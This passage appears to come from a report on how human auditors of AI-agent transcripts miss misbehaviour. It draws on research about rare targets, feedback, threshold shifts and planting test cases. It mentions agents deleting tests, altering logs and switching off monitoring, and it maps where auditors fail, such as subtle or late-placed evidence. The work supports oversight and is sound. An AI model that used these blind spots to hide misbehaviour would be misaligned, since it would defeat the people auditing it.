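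The true effect may be smaller than this average. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues think missing results would be unlikely to overturn the finding.

People also give up sooner when targets are rare, so a higher threshold may not be the only reason they miss them. An auditor who stops reading a long transcript before reaching the command that deletes the test cannot flag it, whatever their threshold. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people lose focus on the task more often when targets are rare, and miss targets during those lapses.

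The formulas for d' and c do not separate these causes cleanly. Suppose an auditor with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 starts to leave one transcript in five unflagged because of inattention. The hit rate falls from 84% to 67% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 13%. The formulas then give a d' of 1.6 and a c of 0.35, as if the auditor had become both less skilled and stricter. Logging how long the auditor spends on each transcript would help distinguish inattention from a raised threshold.

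The closest precedent for a planting programme is a hospital study. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms with invented patient names, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

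The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the extra misses there.

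How much of the difference came from the threshold is less clear. Applying the formulas to the four rates gives a k of 0.84 in the clinic and 0.61 in the laboratory, but d' also differs, at 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the threshold had changed, from 0.61 to 0.84, the miss rate in the clinic would have been about 17%, not 30%. However, the clinical false-alarm rate comes from only 50 readings. If the true rate was 10%, which is within the margin of error, a higher threshold could account for the whole difference.

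### Rare targets can also lower the threshold

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, a series of studies with Harvard University students. In the first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue, without receiving feedback. Half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

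The same thing happened with more complex judgments. In a study with 48 students, threatening faces became rare for half the students, who then began to judge more of the milder faces as threatening. In another study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One of the ambiguous proposals was to give people a plant that caused itching, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction. For half the students, clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, and these students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

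Levari and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the shift in the dot task, but it occurred every time. They told some students in advance that blue dots would become less common. They asked others to keep their answers consistent, and told some of that group that the five most consistent would each earn $10. In another study they made the change abrupt, so that it would be easier to notice. Payment may have helped a little, although a small chance of $10 is a weak incentive. The statistical measure of the shift was 15 for students who could earn the bonus, 22 for those given no special instruction and 28 for those given only the instruction to be consistent.

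Planting cases makes targets more common, and only one of the seven studies by Levari and colleagues tested an increase in prevalence. In that study of 22 students, some saw the share of dots from the blue end rise from 6% to 50%, while the rest saw a stable share. Those who saw the rise became less likely to call a dot blue. If auditors reacted like this, planting more misbehaviour would make them less likely to flag a given case. None of the studies tested an increase with faces or research proposals.

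### Feedback affects the direction

Lyu and colleagues, including Wolfe and Levari, suspected that feedback explained the conflict. Suppose an auditor with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 reviews 1,000 cases. When half contain misbehaviour, the auditor flags half and makes about 80 misses and 80 false alarms. When prevalence falls to 10% and the threshold stays the same, the auditor flags only 23% and makes about 16 misses and 143 false alarms.

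An auditor who gets feedback learns that nine in ten of their mistakes are now false alarms, and may raise their threshold to avoid them. An auditor without feedback can notice only that they are flagging cases much less often, which could mean that misbehaviour has become rarer or that they have become too lenient. If they suspect leniency, they will lower their threshold to compensate.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot task online and analysed data from 51 people. Everyone completed 600 trials with feedback after each answer and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the dots in the first 200 trials came from the blue end, and then the share dropped to 10% without warning. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Sensitivity changed little. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy,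 and with feedback their thresholds again rose.

In the shape experiment, the shift towards a lower threshold appeared only when the trials without feedback came first. People who had feedback first showed no shift in the later trials without it, and seemed to keep the high threshold they had learned.

This downward shift is also less reliable across tasks. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which fingerprint examiners raised their thresholds at low prevalence when they had feedback, but did not change them when they had none. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found the same pattern in people identifying blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, both 25 novices and 21 medical professionals raised their thresholds if they had feedback, though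 the professionals raised theirs by less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly.

Some of the novices in that study provide a rare test of rising prevalence. After a long run of images with feedback, in which only 20% showed blast cells, the feedback stopped and the share returned to 50%. Their thresholds stayed high, with a c of 0.83 over the first 60 images and 0.91 over the last 60. Auditors who have learned from feedback that misbehaviour is rare might similarly fail to notice that the organisation is planting more of it.

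Withholding feedback does not remove the low-prevalence effect if people already know that targets are rare. In an earlier experiment with blood cells, researchers told students the share of blast cells before each block of images but gave no feedback during the main task. The students still missed a larger share of blast cells when these were rarer. Professionals may also expect targets to be rare without being told. In the 2025 study, professionals who began without feedback had a positive c (0.37) even when half of the images showed blast cells.

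Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the average rise in threshold by about one standard deviation. They found no such effect for feedback given after a block of trials, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

For an organisation that plans to plant more cases, these results suggest different effects depending on what auditors learn:

| What auditors learn | Likely effect of planting more cases | Basis |
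|---|---|---|
| The right answer after each case | Threshold falls | Consistent results in search and classification tasks |
| The prevalence, but not the answers | Threshold falls | Students who knew the share of blast cells |
| Neither | Threshold rises or stays the same | A rise with coloured dots; no change with blood cells |

The first row mostly takes the findings of experiments in which prevalence fell and reverses them, and none of the experiments involved AI transcripts. Even so, the last row is a reason for caution. If an organisation planted more cases to make its auditors more vigilant, but kept the plants secret and never reported the results, its auditors would see more blatant misbehaviour than before and notice that they were flagging more. Some might conclude that they had become too suspicious and start to let borderline cases pass.

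### When only some cases bring feedback

In a real audit queue, an organisation can give prompt feedback on planted cases but rarely on the rest. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect in a 2007 study, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only one, which used a similar mix of feedback and no feedback, helped people find rare targets. It placed short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback between longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback. It also increased false alarms.

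Planting test cases does not always work better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserting "catch trials" did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report a field experiment that varied the mix of cases on which labellers got feedback. The 290 participants identified blast cells on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers. Labellers got immediate feedback on these, and their scores on them determined the prizes. They got no feedback on the other two-thirds, 20% of which showed blast cells in every group.

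The researchers set the share of blast cells among the images with feedback to 20% for half of the groups and 50% for the others. They also had some labellers answer yes or no and others use a slider to give the probability that the image showed a blast cell.

When the share was 20%, labellers on average missed 35–40% of the blast cells in the images without feedback and flagged 10–15% of the harmless cells. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blast cells but flagged more harmless ones, and the two error rates became much more even. The labellers applied the threshold they had learned from the images with feedback to the images without it, even though the make-up of those images had not changed.

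An organisation could do the same by giving feedback on a planted set that is half misbehaviour and half benign look-alikes. If auditors got feedback only on planted misbehaviour, they would hear about their misses but not their false alarms, and could lower their thresholds without learning how many more false alarms they were raising. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of cases for measurement, with the same prevalence as the real work. If the misbehaviour is very rare, that set would contain almost none of it, so the organisation would need to measure misses on planted cases without giving feedback on them.

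Because no group worked without feedback, the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from feedback and how much from the higher share of blast cells overall. Participants got feedback on a third of the images, so raising the share of blast cells among those from 20% to 50% also raised the share among all images from 20% to 30%. Participants also got feedback far more often than most auditors would. If an organisation adds 50 planted cases to 1,000 transcripts and gives feedback only on those, auditors get feedback on fewer than 5% of cases.

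### Pooling several auditors' answers

Having several people judge each case is another common way to reduce misses, but a majority vote works only if each person is right more often than not. Suppose each of three auditors independently catches a subtle case with probability h. The chance that at least two of them catch it is:

h³ + 3h²(1 − h)

If h is 60%, the majority catches 65% of such cases. If h is 40%, it catches only 35%, which is worse than one auditor alone. Epping and colleagues found that majority voting had this harmful effect in data from the earlier experiment with students. When 10% of images showed blast cells, the average student missed 51% of those images, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

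Probabilities record doubts that yes-or-no answers hide. In the field experiment, with the 20% share, Epping and colleagues pooled nine labellers' answers for each image. Pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blast cells, and averaged probabilities missed far fewer. Individual labellers missed about as many blast cells with either form of answer, so the benefit came from pooling.

The way an organisation pools its auditors' answers can also affect software trained on them. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the pooled labels, and those trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blast cells in new images. Automated monitors trained on auditors' flags could pick up a similar bias.

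### Recalibrating probabilities

When auditors state probabilities, an organisation can correct them afterwards. Recalibration compares stated probabilities with the known answers to planted cases, and uses the comparison to adjust the answers on every case. Epping and colleagues used a formula that works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p):

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

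Here p is the stated probability and q is the corrected one. Probabilities become more extreme if a is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1, while b moves them all up or down. The values of a and b are the ones that best fit the cases with known answers.

For example, suppose a is 3 and b is 2.8. A stated probability of 36% has log-odds of −0.58. Multiplying by 3 and adding 2.8 gives 1.07, or a corrected probability of about 75%. The same correction changes 10% to 2% and 28% to 50%. If the organisation flags every case above 50%, the correction therefore lowers its threshold from a stated probability of 50% to 28%. The correction doesn't change how the answers rank the cases, so it cannot make anyone better at telling misbehaviour from harmless behaviour.

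Epping and colleagues first applied the formula to each labeller separately. With the 20% share, individual labellers then missed more blast cells, about 60%, and flagged only about 3% of the harmless cells. The researchers say that individual recalibration can overcorrect when targets are rare and can be unstable when a labeller has seen few images with known answers.

The formula for the best threshold suggests that most of this was the expected result of minimising total mistakes at low prevalence. The labellers' original error rates imply a d' of about 1.5. With 20% prevalence and misses and false alarms weighted equally, β is 4 and the best threshold gives a miss rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, close to what the researchers observed. If the recalibrated probabilities were accurate, flagging at 50% would minimise the total number of mistakes, even though it would miss most of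 the targets at 20% prevalence.

The remedy is to change the cut-off to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. If q is the accurate probability that a case is misbehaviour, the expected harm from passing it is q times the harm of a miss, and the expected harm from flagging it is (1 − q) times the harm of a false alarm. An organisation that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag every case with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%.

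When Epping and colleagues averaged the recalibrated answers of nine labellers, the averages were much too low. Of the images with an average between 29% and 43%, about 75% showed blast cells. One likely reason is that averaging doesn't treat agreement as extra evidence. If only a fifth of images show blast cells and nine people each say 36%, each has seen something that makes a blast cell more likely than usual. Their impressions together are stronger evidence than any one alone, but the average is still 36%.

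Applying the formula a second time, to the averages, corrected this. Misses fell to about 9%, while false alarms were still only about 3%. Those rates imply a d' of about 3.2, roughly twice that of an individual labeller. Pooling had ranked the images well, and the second recalibration set a sensible threshold on that ranking.

AI auditors could state probabilities too, as those in the sabotage study did. But an organisation needs enough planted cases to estimate a and b, and those cases must resemble the real ones. A correction fitted only to blatant cases could be badly wrong for subtle ones. The organisation must also match the real prevalence of misbehaviour or adjust for the difference, because a correction fitted to a planted set that is half misbehaviour will overstate the probability of misbehaviour in a queue where it is rare.

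### False feedback

Some researchers have lowered people's thresholds by misleading them about their mistakes. In 2012, Schwark and colleagues had people search for letters and gave them mostly accurate feedback, but on 20% of the trials without a target, they falsely told people that they had missed one. Kunar and colleagues report that people then missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms. Participants in the 2012 study also gained points for correct answers and lost them for mistakes, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

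Kunar and colleagues tested feedback without points. Their 60 participants, who had no medical training, looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block of images, the researchers told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but again raised more false alarms. Their thresholds fell, but their sensitivity did not change. They also took longer to decide that an image was clear. A third group, told it was doing better than average, performed like the group without feedback.

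In a second experiment, the researchers falsely told participants they were making too many misses and too many false alarms, to see whether that would reduce both. The participants' thresholds still fell and false alarms rose, but misses did not fall significantly.

False feedback would be a poor tool for an audit programme. Telling auditors that they missed misbehaviour in a harmless transcript teaches them to treat harmless behaviour as misbehaviour. Auditors can also reread the transcript and find nothing wrong with it. Schwark and colleagues acknowledge that deceiving people may be unethical, and Lyu and colleagues doubt that the method would keep working once people knew the feedback was unreliable.

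An honest message about the stakes may have some of the same benefit. In another experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 20 people read a passage about the harm that missed or wrong diagnoses can do, and 20 others read a neutral description of breast screening. Those who read about the harm had lower thresholds and missed fewer cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The experiment took place in a single session, so it did not test whether the effect would last through months of auditing.

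## Mixing easy and hard cases under a single threshold

An organisation can shift its auditors' threshold by changing how subtle the planted cases are, even if the number of cases stays the same. If auditors hold every transcript to the same threshold, replacing subtle cases with blatant ones gives them a good reason to raise it. They will then miss subtle misbehaviour more often, even though they are no worse at telling it apart from acceptable behaviour.

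### Three mixes

Suppose the suspiciousness of harmless transcripts follows a bell curve centred at 0. The curve for subtle misbehaviour is centred at 1, the curve for blatant misbehaviour is centred at 3, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. Half of the transcripts contain misbehaviour, all of it planted, and the auditor considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad.

The best threshold is the point where the harmless curve is exactly as high as the curve for misbehaviour as a whole. If b is the share of misbehaviour that is blatant, that point, x, satisfies:

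(1 − b) × exp(x − 1/2) + b × exp(3x − 9/2) = 1

The two exponentials are the likelihood ratios for subtle and blatant cases, from the same formula as before with a d' of 1 and 3. Solving the equation for three mixes gives:

| Planted cases | Best threshold | Subtle cases caught | Blatant cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subtle | 0.50 | 69% | 99% | 31% |
| Half subtle, half blatant | 1.05 | 48% | 97% | 15% |
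| All blatant | 1.50 | 31% | 93% | 7% |

When a queue contains only one kind of misbehaviour, the figure for the other kind is the share of such cases the auditor would catch if they appeared. The auditor's sensitivity to subtle cases, z(H) − z(F), is 1 in every row. With the even mix, for example, z(H) is −0.05 and z(F) is −1.05.

The threshold rises because blatant cases rarely look only mildly suspicious. At a suspiciousness of 0.5, the subtle and harmless curves are equally high, while the blatant curve is about a twentieth as high. When the organisation replaces half of the subtle cases with blatant ones, it removes nearly half of the misbehaviour at this level but none of the harmless transcripts. A transcript that was equally likely to be harmless or to contain misbehaviour is now nearly twice as likely to be harmless as to contain misbehaviour.

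Raising the threshold is correct by the auditor's own standard. In 1,000 transcripts with the even mix, raising it from 0.5 to 1.05 reduces the number of mistakes from about 233 to about 210. This reduction comes entirely from fewer false alarms, while the number of subtle cases missed rises from 77 to 130 out of 250.

### Blatant plants among subtle real cases

In a working queue, some of the misbehaviour is real, and the organisation cannot choose how subtle it is. Return to the 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain real misbehaviour, and suppose that all 20 cases are subtle. The auditor considers a miss 14 times as bad as a false alarm. If the auditor adapts perfectly to the queue, adding 50 planted cases has these effects:

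| Planted cases | Best threshold | Real cases caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 5 | 39 |
| 50 blatant | 1.28 | 8 | 98 |
| 50 subtle | 0.50 | 14 | 302 |

Even blatant planted cases lower auditors' threshold for flagging, because they make misbehaviour more common. On this account, adding blatant cases to a queue that had no planted cases doesn't lower the hit rate, but it helps much less than adding subtle ones. The hit rate falls when an organisation replaces subtle planted cases with blatant ones.

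The threshold of 0.5 in the last row would suit an organisation that considers a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that agreed with the auditor's ratio of 14 would do better to plant no test cases and accept the five catches, or to measure its auditors on a separate queue.

The calculation also assumes that auditors have an accurate idea of the mix, which they may not, particularly if nobody tells them which cases were planted. It leaves out relative judgment too. A subtle case could look less suspicious beside blatant ones, which would change the auditor's impression of the case.

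### When separate thresholds would be better

If an auditor can judge transcripts only by how suspicious they look, a single threshold is the best option. The auditor can't apply a lower threshold to subtle misbehaviour, because that would require knowing that a transcript contained misbehaviour before deciding whether it did. Separate thresholds make sense only when the auditor can use some visible feature to sort all transcripts, including the harmless ones, into groups.

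The type of task could be such a feature. Suppose that misbehaviour is always subtle in test maintenance and always blatant in database work, and that half of the transcripts of each type are harmless. The best thresholds are then 0.5 for test maintenance and 1.5 for database work. An auditor who used a threshold of 1.05 for everything would flag too few transcripts in test maintenance and too many in database work. With 500 transcripts of each type, switching to the two separate thresholds would reduce the auditor's mistakes from about 210 to 188 and raise the share of subtle cases caught from 48% to 69%. Psychologists have argued for more than two decades over whether people can use separate thresholds in this way.

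### The case for a single threshold

In 2000, the vision researchers Andrei Gorea and Dov Sagi asked people to detect a faint pattern that appeared either alone or with another pattern of a different contrast. The main result, according to Lee, Denison and Ma (2023) in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*, was that the false-alarm rate for a pattern changed when the other pattern accompanied it. A false alarm is a report of a pattern that is absent, so the pattern's own strength can't explain the change. Gorea and Sagi concluded that people could not maintain a separate threshold for each pattern and judged both against a single one. In a study published the following year, they found the same for detecting small increases in contrast.

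Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues used the same idea to explain the results of their 2011 experiment. A cue directed people's attention to parts of a display, and the researchers adjusted the contrast so that d' was the same for attended and unattended patterns. People were more willing to report seeing a pattern where they were not attending. The researchers reasoned that inattention makes impressions noisier, so more of them cross an unchanged threshold.

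Both conclusions depend on how noisy people's impressions were in each condition, which the experiments could not measure. Kontsevich, Chen and colleagues (2002) objected that Gorea and Sagi had simply assumed the noise was constant. A false-alarm rate shows how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the middle of the "absent" curve, so we can't work out the threshold's actual position without knowing how large a standard deviation is.

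Lee and colleagues, whose work comes partly from Rachel Denison's laboratory at Boston University, show how much this matters. Write σ for the spread of both curves, m for the middle of the "present" curve and k for the threshold. Then:

d' = m / σ

c = (k − m/2) / σ

An experiment measures two quantities, d' and c, but they depend on three unknowns, so many values of the threshold k fit the same data. Suppose that inattention doubles σ from 1 to 2, and that the threshold for attended patterns is 1. To keep the same false-alarm rate of 16%, people would have to raise the threshold for unattended patterns to 2. The 2011 result implies only that they set it below 2. They might have left it at 1, as the single-threshold theory holds, which would raise false alarms to 31%. They could equally have moved it to 1.4, with false alarms at 24%, in which case the threshold is flexible but did not move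 far enough to keep the rate at 16%.

The same problem affects audits. If tired auditors form more erratic impressions of harmless transcripts, their false-alarm rate will rise even though their threshold has not moved. The k from the earlier formulas will fall, because those formulas measure it in units of the harmless curve's spread.

### Thresholds that attract each other

According to Lee and colleagues, a test is fair only if the researchers know the scale on which people are judging and people have a reason to move their threshold. Many ordinary tasks give people no such reason, because the best threshold between two equally wide distributions of impressions stays midway between them however noisy the impressions become.

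A task that meets both conditions shows people a tilted pattern and asks whether it came from a narrow or a broad range of tilts, both centred on horizontal. Patterns close to horizontal more often come from the narrow range. The best boundary between "narrow" and "broad" changes when people see the tilt less clearly. Denison and colleagues used this task in 2018 and found that people moved their boundaries when their attention varied, and that these boundaries were close to the best ones.

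Other experiments found that people moved their thresholds too little. In a 2012 study by Zak and colleagues, some people used the same threshold in two conditions, and others used two thresholds that were too close together. Researchers call this pull of one threshold toward the other "criterion attraction". People who knew how the experiment worked came closer to the best thresholds than people who did not.

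Rahnev (2021) measured the strength of the pull in *A robust confidence–accuracy dissociation via criterion attraction*. The 26 people in the analysis judged whether striped patterns came from a group that tended to lean left or one that tended to lean right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the narrow condition, the groups' average tilts were 2.4° either side of vertical, with a standard deviation of 6°. In the wide condition, both figures were three times as large. The two conditions were therefore equally difficult, but the ideal confidence thresholds were three times as far from vertical in the wide condition, so a tilt that justified high confidence in the narrow condition justified much less in the wide one.

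Participants knew all this. The conditions alternated in labelled blocks of 50 trials, and participants received feedback after every answer. Even so, the thresholds in the wide condition were only about twice as far from vertical as those in the narrow one. They had moved a third of the way towards merging. Accuracy was the same in both conditions, but average confidence was 2.81 in the wide condition and 2.43 in the narrow one, and 25 of the 26 participants were more confident in the wide condition.

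Rahnev concludes that thresholds are only partly independent, and that researchers should measure how strongly they interact. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far. If an auditor's threshold for test maintenance moved a third of the way from 0.5 to the shared value of 1.05, to 0.68, the hit rate for subtle cases would fall from 69% to 62%. Complete merging would cause a much larger drop.

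Applying this result to auditing is an extrapolation, and the two tasks match only loosely. Rahnev's participants showed attraction only in their confidence. The boundary between "left" and "right" was vertical in both conditions, so nothing pulled it away from its ideal position. An auditor's decision to flag may resemble a confidence rating if the organisation's rule is to flag only when fairly sure. Rahnev suspects that the effect extends to such judgments, and gives an example that nobody appears to have tested: a teacher with a mixed pile of essays by ten-year-olds and thirteen-year-olds might mark the younger children too harshly and the older ones too generously, even with the age on every essay.

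### Helping auditors keep thresholds apart

The most useful step is probably to give auditors a visible cue and tell them what it means. Rahnev points out that people who didn't know there were two conditions would probably use one set of thresholds for both, which would be rational. The cue should be something that real, planted and harmless transcripts share, such as the type of task or the agent's permissions, because a label that marked a case as subtle would reveal that it was planted. The instructions could explain that misbehaviour in test maintenance tends to leave little trace, so a small discrepancy there deserves a flag, whereas one in database work may not.

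Grouping transcripts by type may also help. In Rahnev's experiment, the gap in confidence between the conditions fell from 0.54 points in the first ten trials of a block to 0.24 in the third ten, but it was 0.38 in the last ten. Auditors who switch between types with every transcript might show more attraction, but the experiment did not test this.

Cues can also mislead when the mix changes. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), a review by Rahnev, describes an experiment in which people learned that certain cues went with easy or difficult tasks. When the researchers reversed the difficulty without warning, people's confidence kept following the cues, but their accuracy did not. If an organisation starts planting subtle cases in database work, it should tell auditors that misbehaviour there is no longer always obvious.

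The review also describes "confidence leak", in which people are more confident about a trial that follows an easier one, even if the task is different and they are no more accurate. An auditor who has just dealt with a wiped database might be too sure of the next verdict, whether it is a flag or a pass. Organisations that use confidence ratings to estimate thresholds should randomise which kind of case comes before each probe. Otherwise, a mix with more blatant cases could change the ratings on the probes simply because more probes follow an easy decision.

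### Easy and hard targets in visual search

A threshold experiment presents one impression at a time, but an auditor has to find the evidence in a long transcript before judging it. Visual search studies, in which people look for targets among distractors, are closer to that part of the job. They show that the relative frequency of different targets affects performance, though not always as a single threshold would predict.

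*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes an experiment in which people looked for two targets at once, one rarer than the other. They missed the rarer target more often and were slower to respond when they found it. Earlier studies had found the same pattern. A single threshold can't easily explain this, since it would rise or fall for both targets together. People seem to expect particular targets, and to need more evidence or more time for the ones they don't expect.

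*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. *Rare, but obviously there* (Biggs, Adamo and Mitroff, 2014) reported effects of both frequency and salience, which is how much an item stands out, so rare, inconspicuous items are hard to detect for both reasons. A specific item can also be far rarer than its category. In mammography, about 0.5% of cases contain cancer, but architectural distortion, one possible sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

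If auditors' expectations are specific to each kind of misbehaviour, the planted set needs several subtle examples of every kind the organisation most wants to catch. A large total of subtle cases is not enough, because auditors who have seen many deleted tests could still be unprepared for an agent that quietly alters a log.

A transcript can also contain more than one act of misbehaviour. Finding one abnormality can make radiologists more likely to miss another, an effect they call "satisfaction of search". Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, ran ten experiments with untrained people and non-medical images and found that the relative frequency of different types of target affected these misses. But Clark, Cain and colleagues (2010) found that people were as accurate with two targets as with one when the targets were tools and bottles that were easy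 to tell from the distractors.

The effect is also hard to measure. The usual method compares how often people find a target that appears alone with how often they find it after finding another. But people choose which target they find first, and they may pass over a target because it is hard to see in that display. The comparison can then overstate how much finding the first target reduced their chance of finding the second.

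If satisfaction of search affects auditors, the danger is greatest when an organisation plants a fault in a real transcript. An auditor who spots an obvious planted fault may flag the transcript without noticing a real, subtle one elsewhere in it. The organisation would attribute the flag to the planted fault, count a hit, and return the transcript to the "harmless" pile. It should therefore have someone else read the original version of any real transcript it modifies.

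Planting only subtle cases has a drawback too. In the threshold example, an auditor used to subtle cases catches 99% of blatant ones, but this assumes that the auditor sees them. In *Inattentional blindness for a salient target in visual search*, Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) had people look for an O among Cs whose gaps were so small that the O was hard to spot. After 32 of these searches, the gaps suddenly became large and the O stood out. On that trial, each extra item added 147 milliseconds to the search, compared with 66 on later trials of the same kind.

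In a further experiment with brief displays, people often failed to notice the unexpectedly obvious O, but they reported it almost perfectly after it had appeared repeatedly. Their eye movements suggested that they had learned from the hard searches to focus on a small area at a time. An auditor who compares files line by line might likewise overlook the agent's plain statement that it has switched off the monitoring. Keeping a few blatant cases in the mix would guard against this and raise the best threshold only a little. In the three-mix example, it rises from 0.50 to 0.70 when a fifth of the cases are blatant.

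### A raised threshold or an early stop

Blatant cases could also lead auditors to stop reading too soon. If most misbehaviour is obvious within the first few minutes, an auditor may learn to pass any transcript that still looks clean at that point.

Researchers disagree about how much early stopping contributes to misses in visual search. Satisfaction of search was originally explained by people stopping once they had found something, but later studies, including the one by Fleck and colleagues, showed that they carry on looking. Mitroff, Adamo and Cain (2018), in *Satisfaction at last*, nevertheless reported new evidence for the original explanation. For rare targets, the two-target experiments suggest that early stopping is not the whole explanation, because it should affect both targets. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) reached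 a similar conclusion for displays that change over time, attributing the misses to how much evidence an item needs before it registers rather than to how soon people give up.

Haste can still cause misses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that people responded faster when targets were rare and missed many of them, but missed few when they could correct their answers. These searches took seconds, whereas an audit may take an hour, so auditors probably make fewer hasty mistakes. Letting them reopen a transcript they have just passed is easy enough to be worth trying anyway.

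An auditor's hit rate can fall because their threshold rose or because they stopped reading early, and the hit rate alone doesn't show which. In the three-mix example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.05 lowers the share of subtle cases an auditor catches from 69% to 48%. The share also falls to 48% (0.7 × 69%) if the auditor keeps the threshold at 0.5 but stops before reaching the evidence in 30% of transcripts.

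To separate the two, an organisation can place the same subtle fault near the beginning of some transcripts and near the end of others. Suppose that the auditor who stops early always reads the beginning, and passes any transcript left unfinished unless something has already looked suspicious:

| | Threshold rises to 1.05 | Early stop in 30% of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle cases caught, evidence near the beginning | 48% | 69% |
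| Subtle cases caught, evidence near the end | 48% | 48% |
| False alarms | 15% | 22–31% |

The false-alarm rate for the auditor who stops early depends on where the suspicious details appear in the harmless look-alikes. The rate stays at 31% if they appear near the beginning and falls to 22% if they appear near the end. Logs of which files the auditor opened would be a more direct check.

The remedies differ as well. An auditor with a raised threshold needs a larger share of subtle cases, or clearer instructions about how serious a miss is. For an auditor who stops early, the organisation could require certain checks before passing a transcript, such as comparing the agent's summary with the files it changed. It should also plant some faults late in long transcripts, so that auditors learn that a clean beginning is weak evidence that the rest is clean.

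## How the range and ranking of cases shape what looks suspicious

The calculations so far treat each transcript's suspiciousness as fixed, so a new mix can change only the auditor's threshold. But people also judge by comparison, so a deleted test may look trivial to an auditor who has spent a week reviewing cases of wiped databases. Range-frequency theory predicts how much such comparisons matter and which features of the mix drive them. The evidence for it comes from people judging exam results, numbers and simple shapes, so applying it to AI audits is an extrapolation.

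### From the average to the range and ranking

Parducci developed range-frequency theory in response to an older theory by the psychologist Harry Helson. Helson held that people judge things against an "adaptation level", which in the simplest version of his theory is the average of what they have recently seen. Things seem large if they are above that level and small if they are below it. If this is right, a transcript should look equally suspicious in any two queues with the same average suspiciousness.

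In the 1960s, Parducci proposed that people instead compromise between two habits. One is to divide the range evenly, so someone who rates transcripts from 1 to 5 tends to reserve the 5 for the top fifth of the range, even if only one transcript falls there. The other is to use every rating equally often, so the most suspicious fifth of the transcripts get a 5, however mild they are.

Each habit has its own formula. Let s be the suspiciousness of a case, and let min and max be the lowest and highest values in the queue. The range value is the position of the case between those two extremes:

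R = (s − min) / (max − min)

The frequency value is the position of the case in the ranking. With N cases, ranked from the least suspicious upwards, it is:

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Cases with equal suspiciousness share the average of their ranks. The judgment is a weighted average of the two values:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher w gives the range more influence. J also runs from 0 for the least suspicious case in the queue to 1 for the most suspicious.

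### One action in three queues

Suppose w is 0.5, the auditor flags any case with a J of at least 0.5, and the session with the deleted test has a suspiciousness of 4. The table shows this session in three queues of ten cases each.

| Queue | Suspiciousness of the ten cases | R | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blatant cases | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| One blatant case | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
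| Five blatant cases | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The auditor flags the deleted test when there are no blatant cases and passes it when there are five, although the session and the cut-off are the same.

The middle row separates the effect of range from the effect of ranking. It differs from the top row only in its most extreme case, which is 10 instead of 6. The deleted test keeps its rank but is now less than halfway up the range, and J falls by 0.13. Between the middle and bottom rows, the range stays the same while the deleted test drops from eighth place to fifth, which lowers J by another 0.17.

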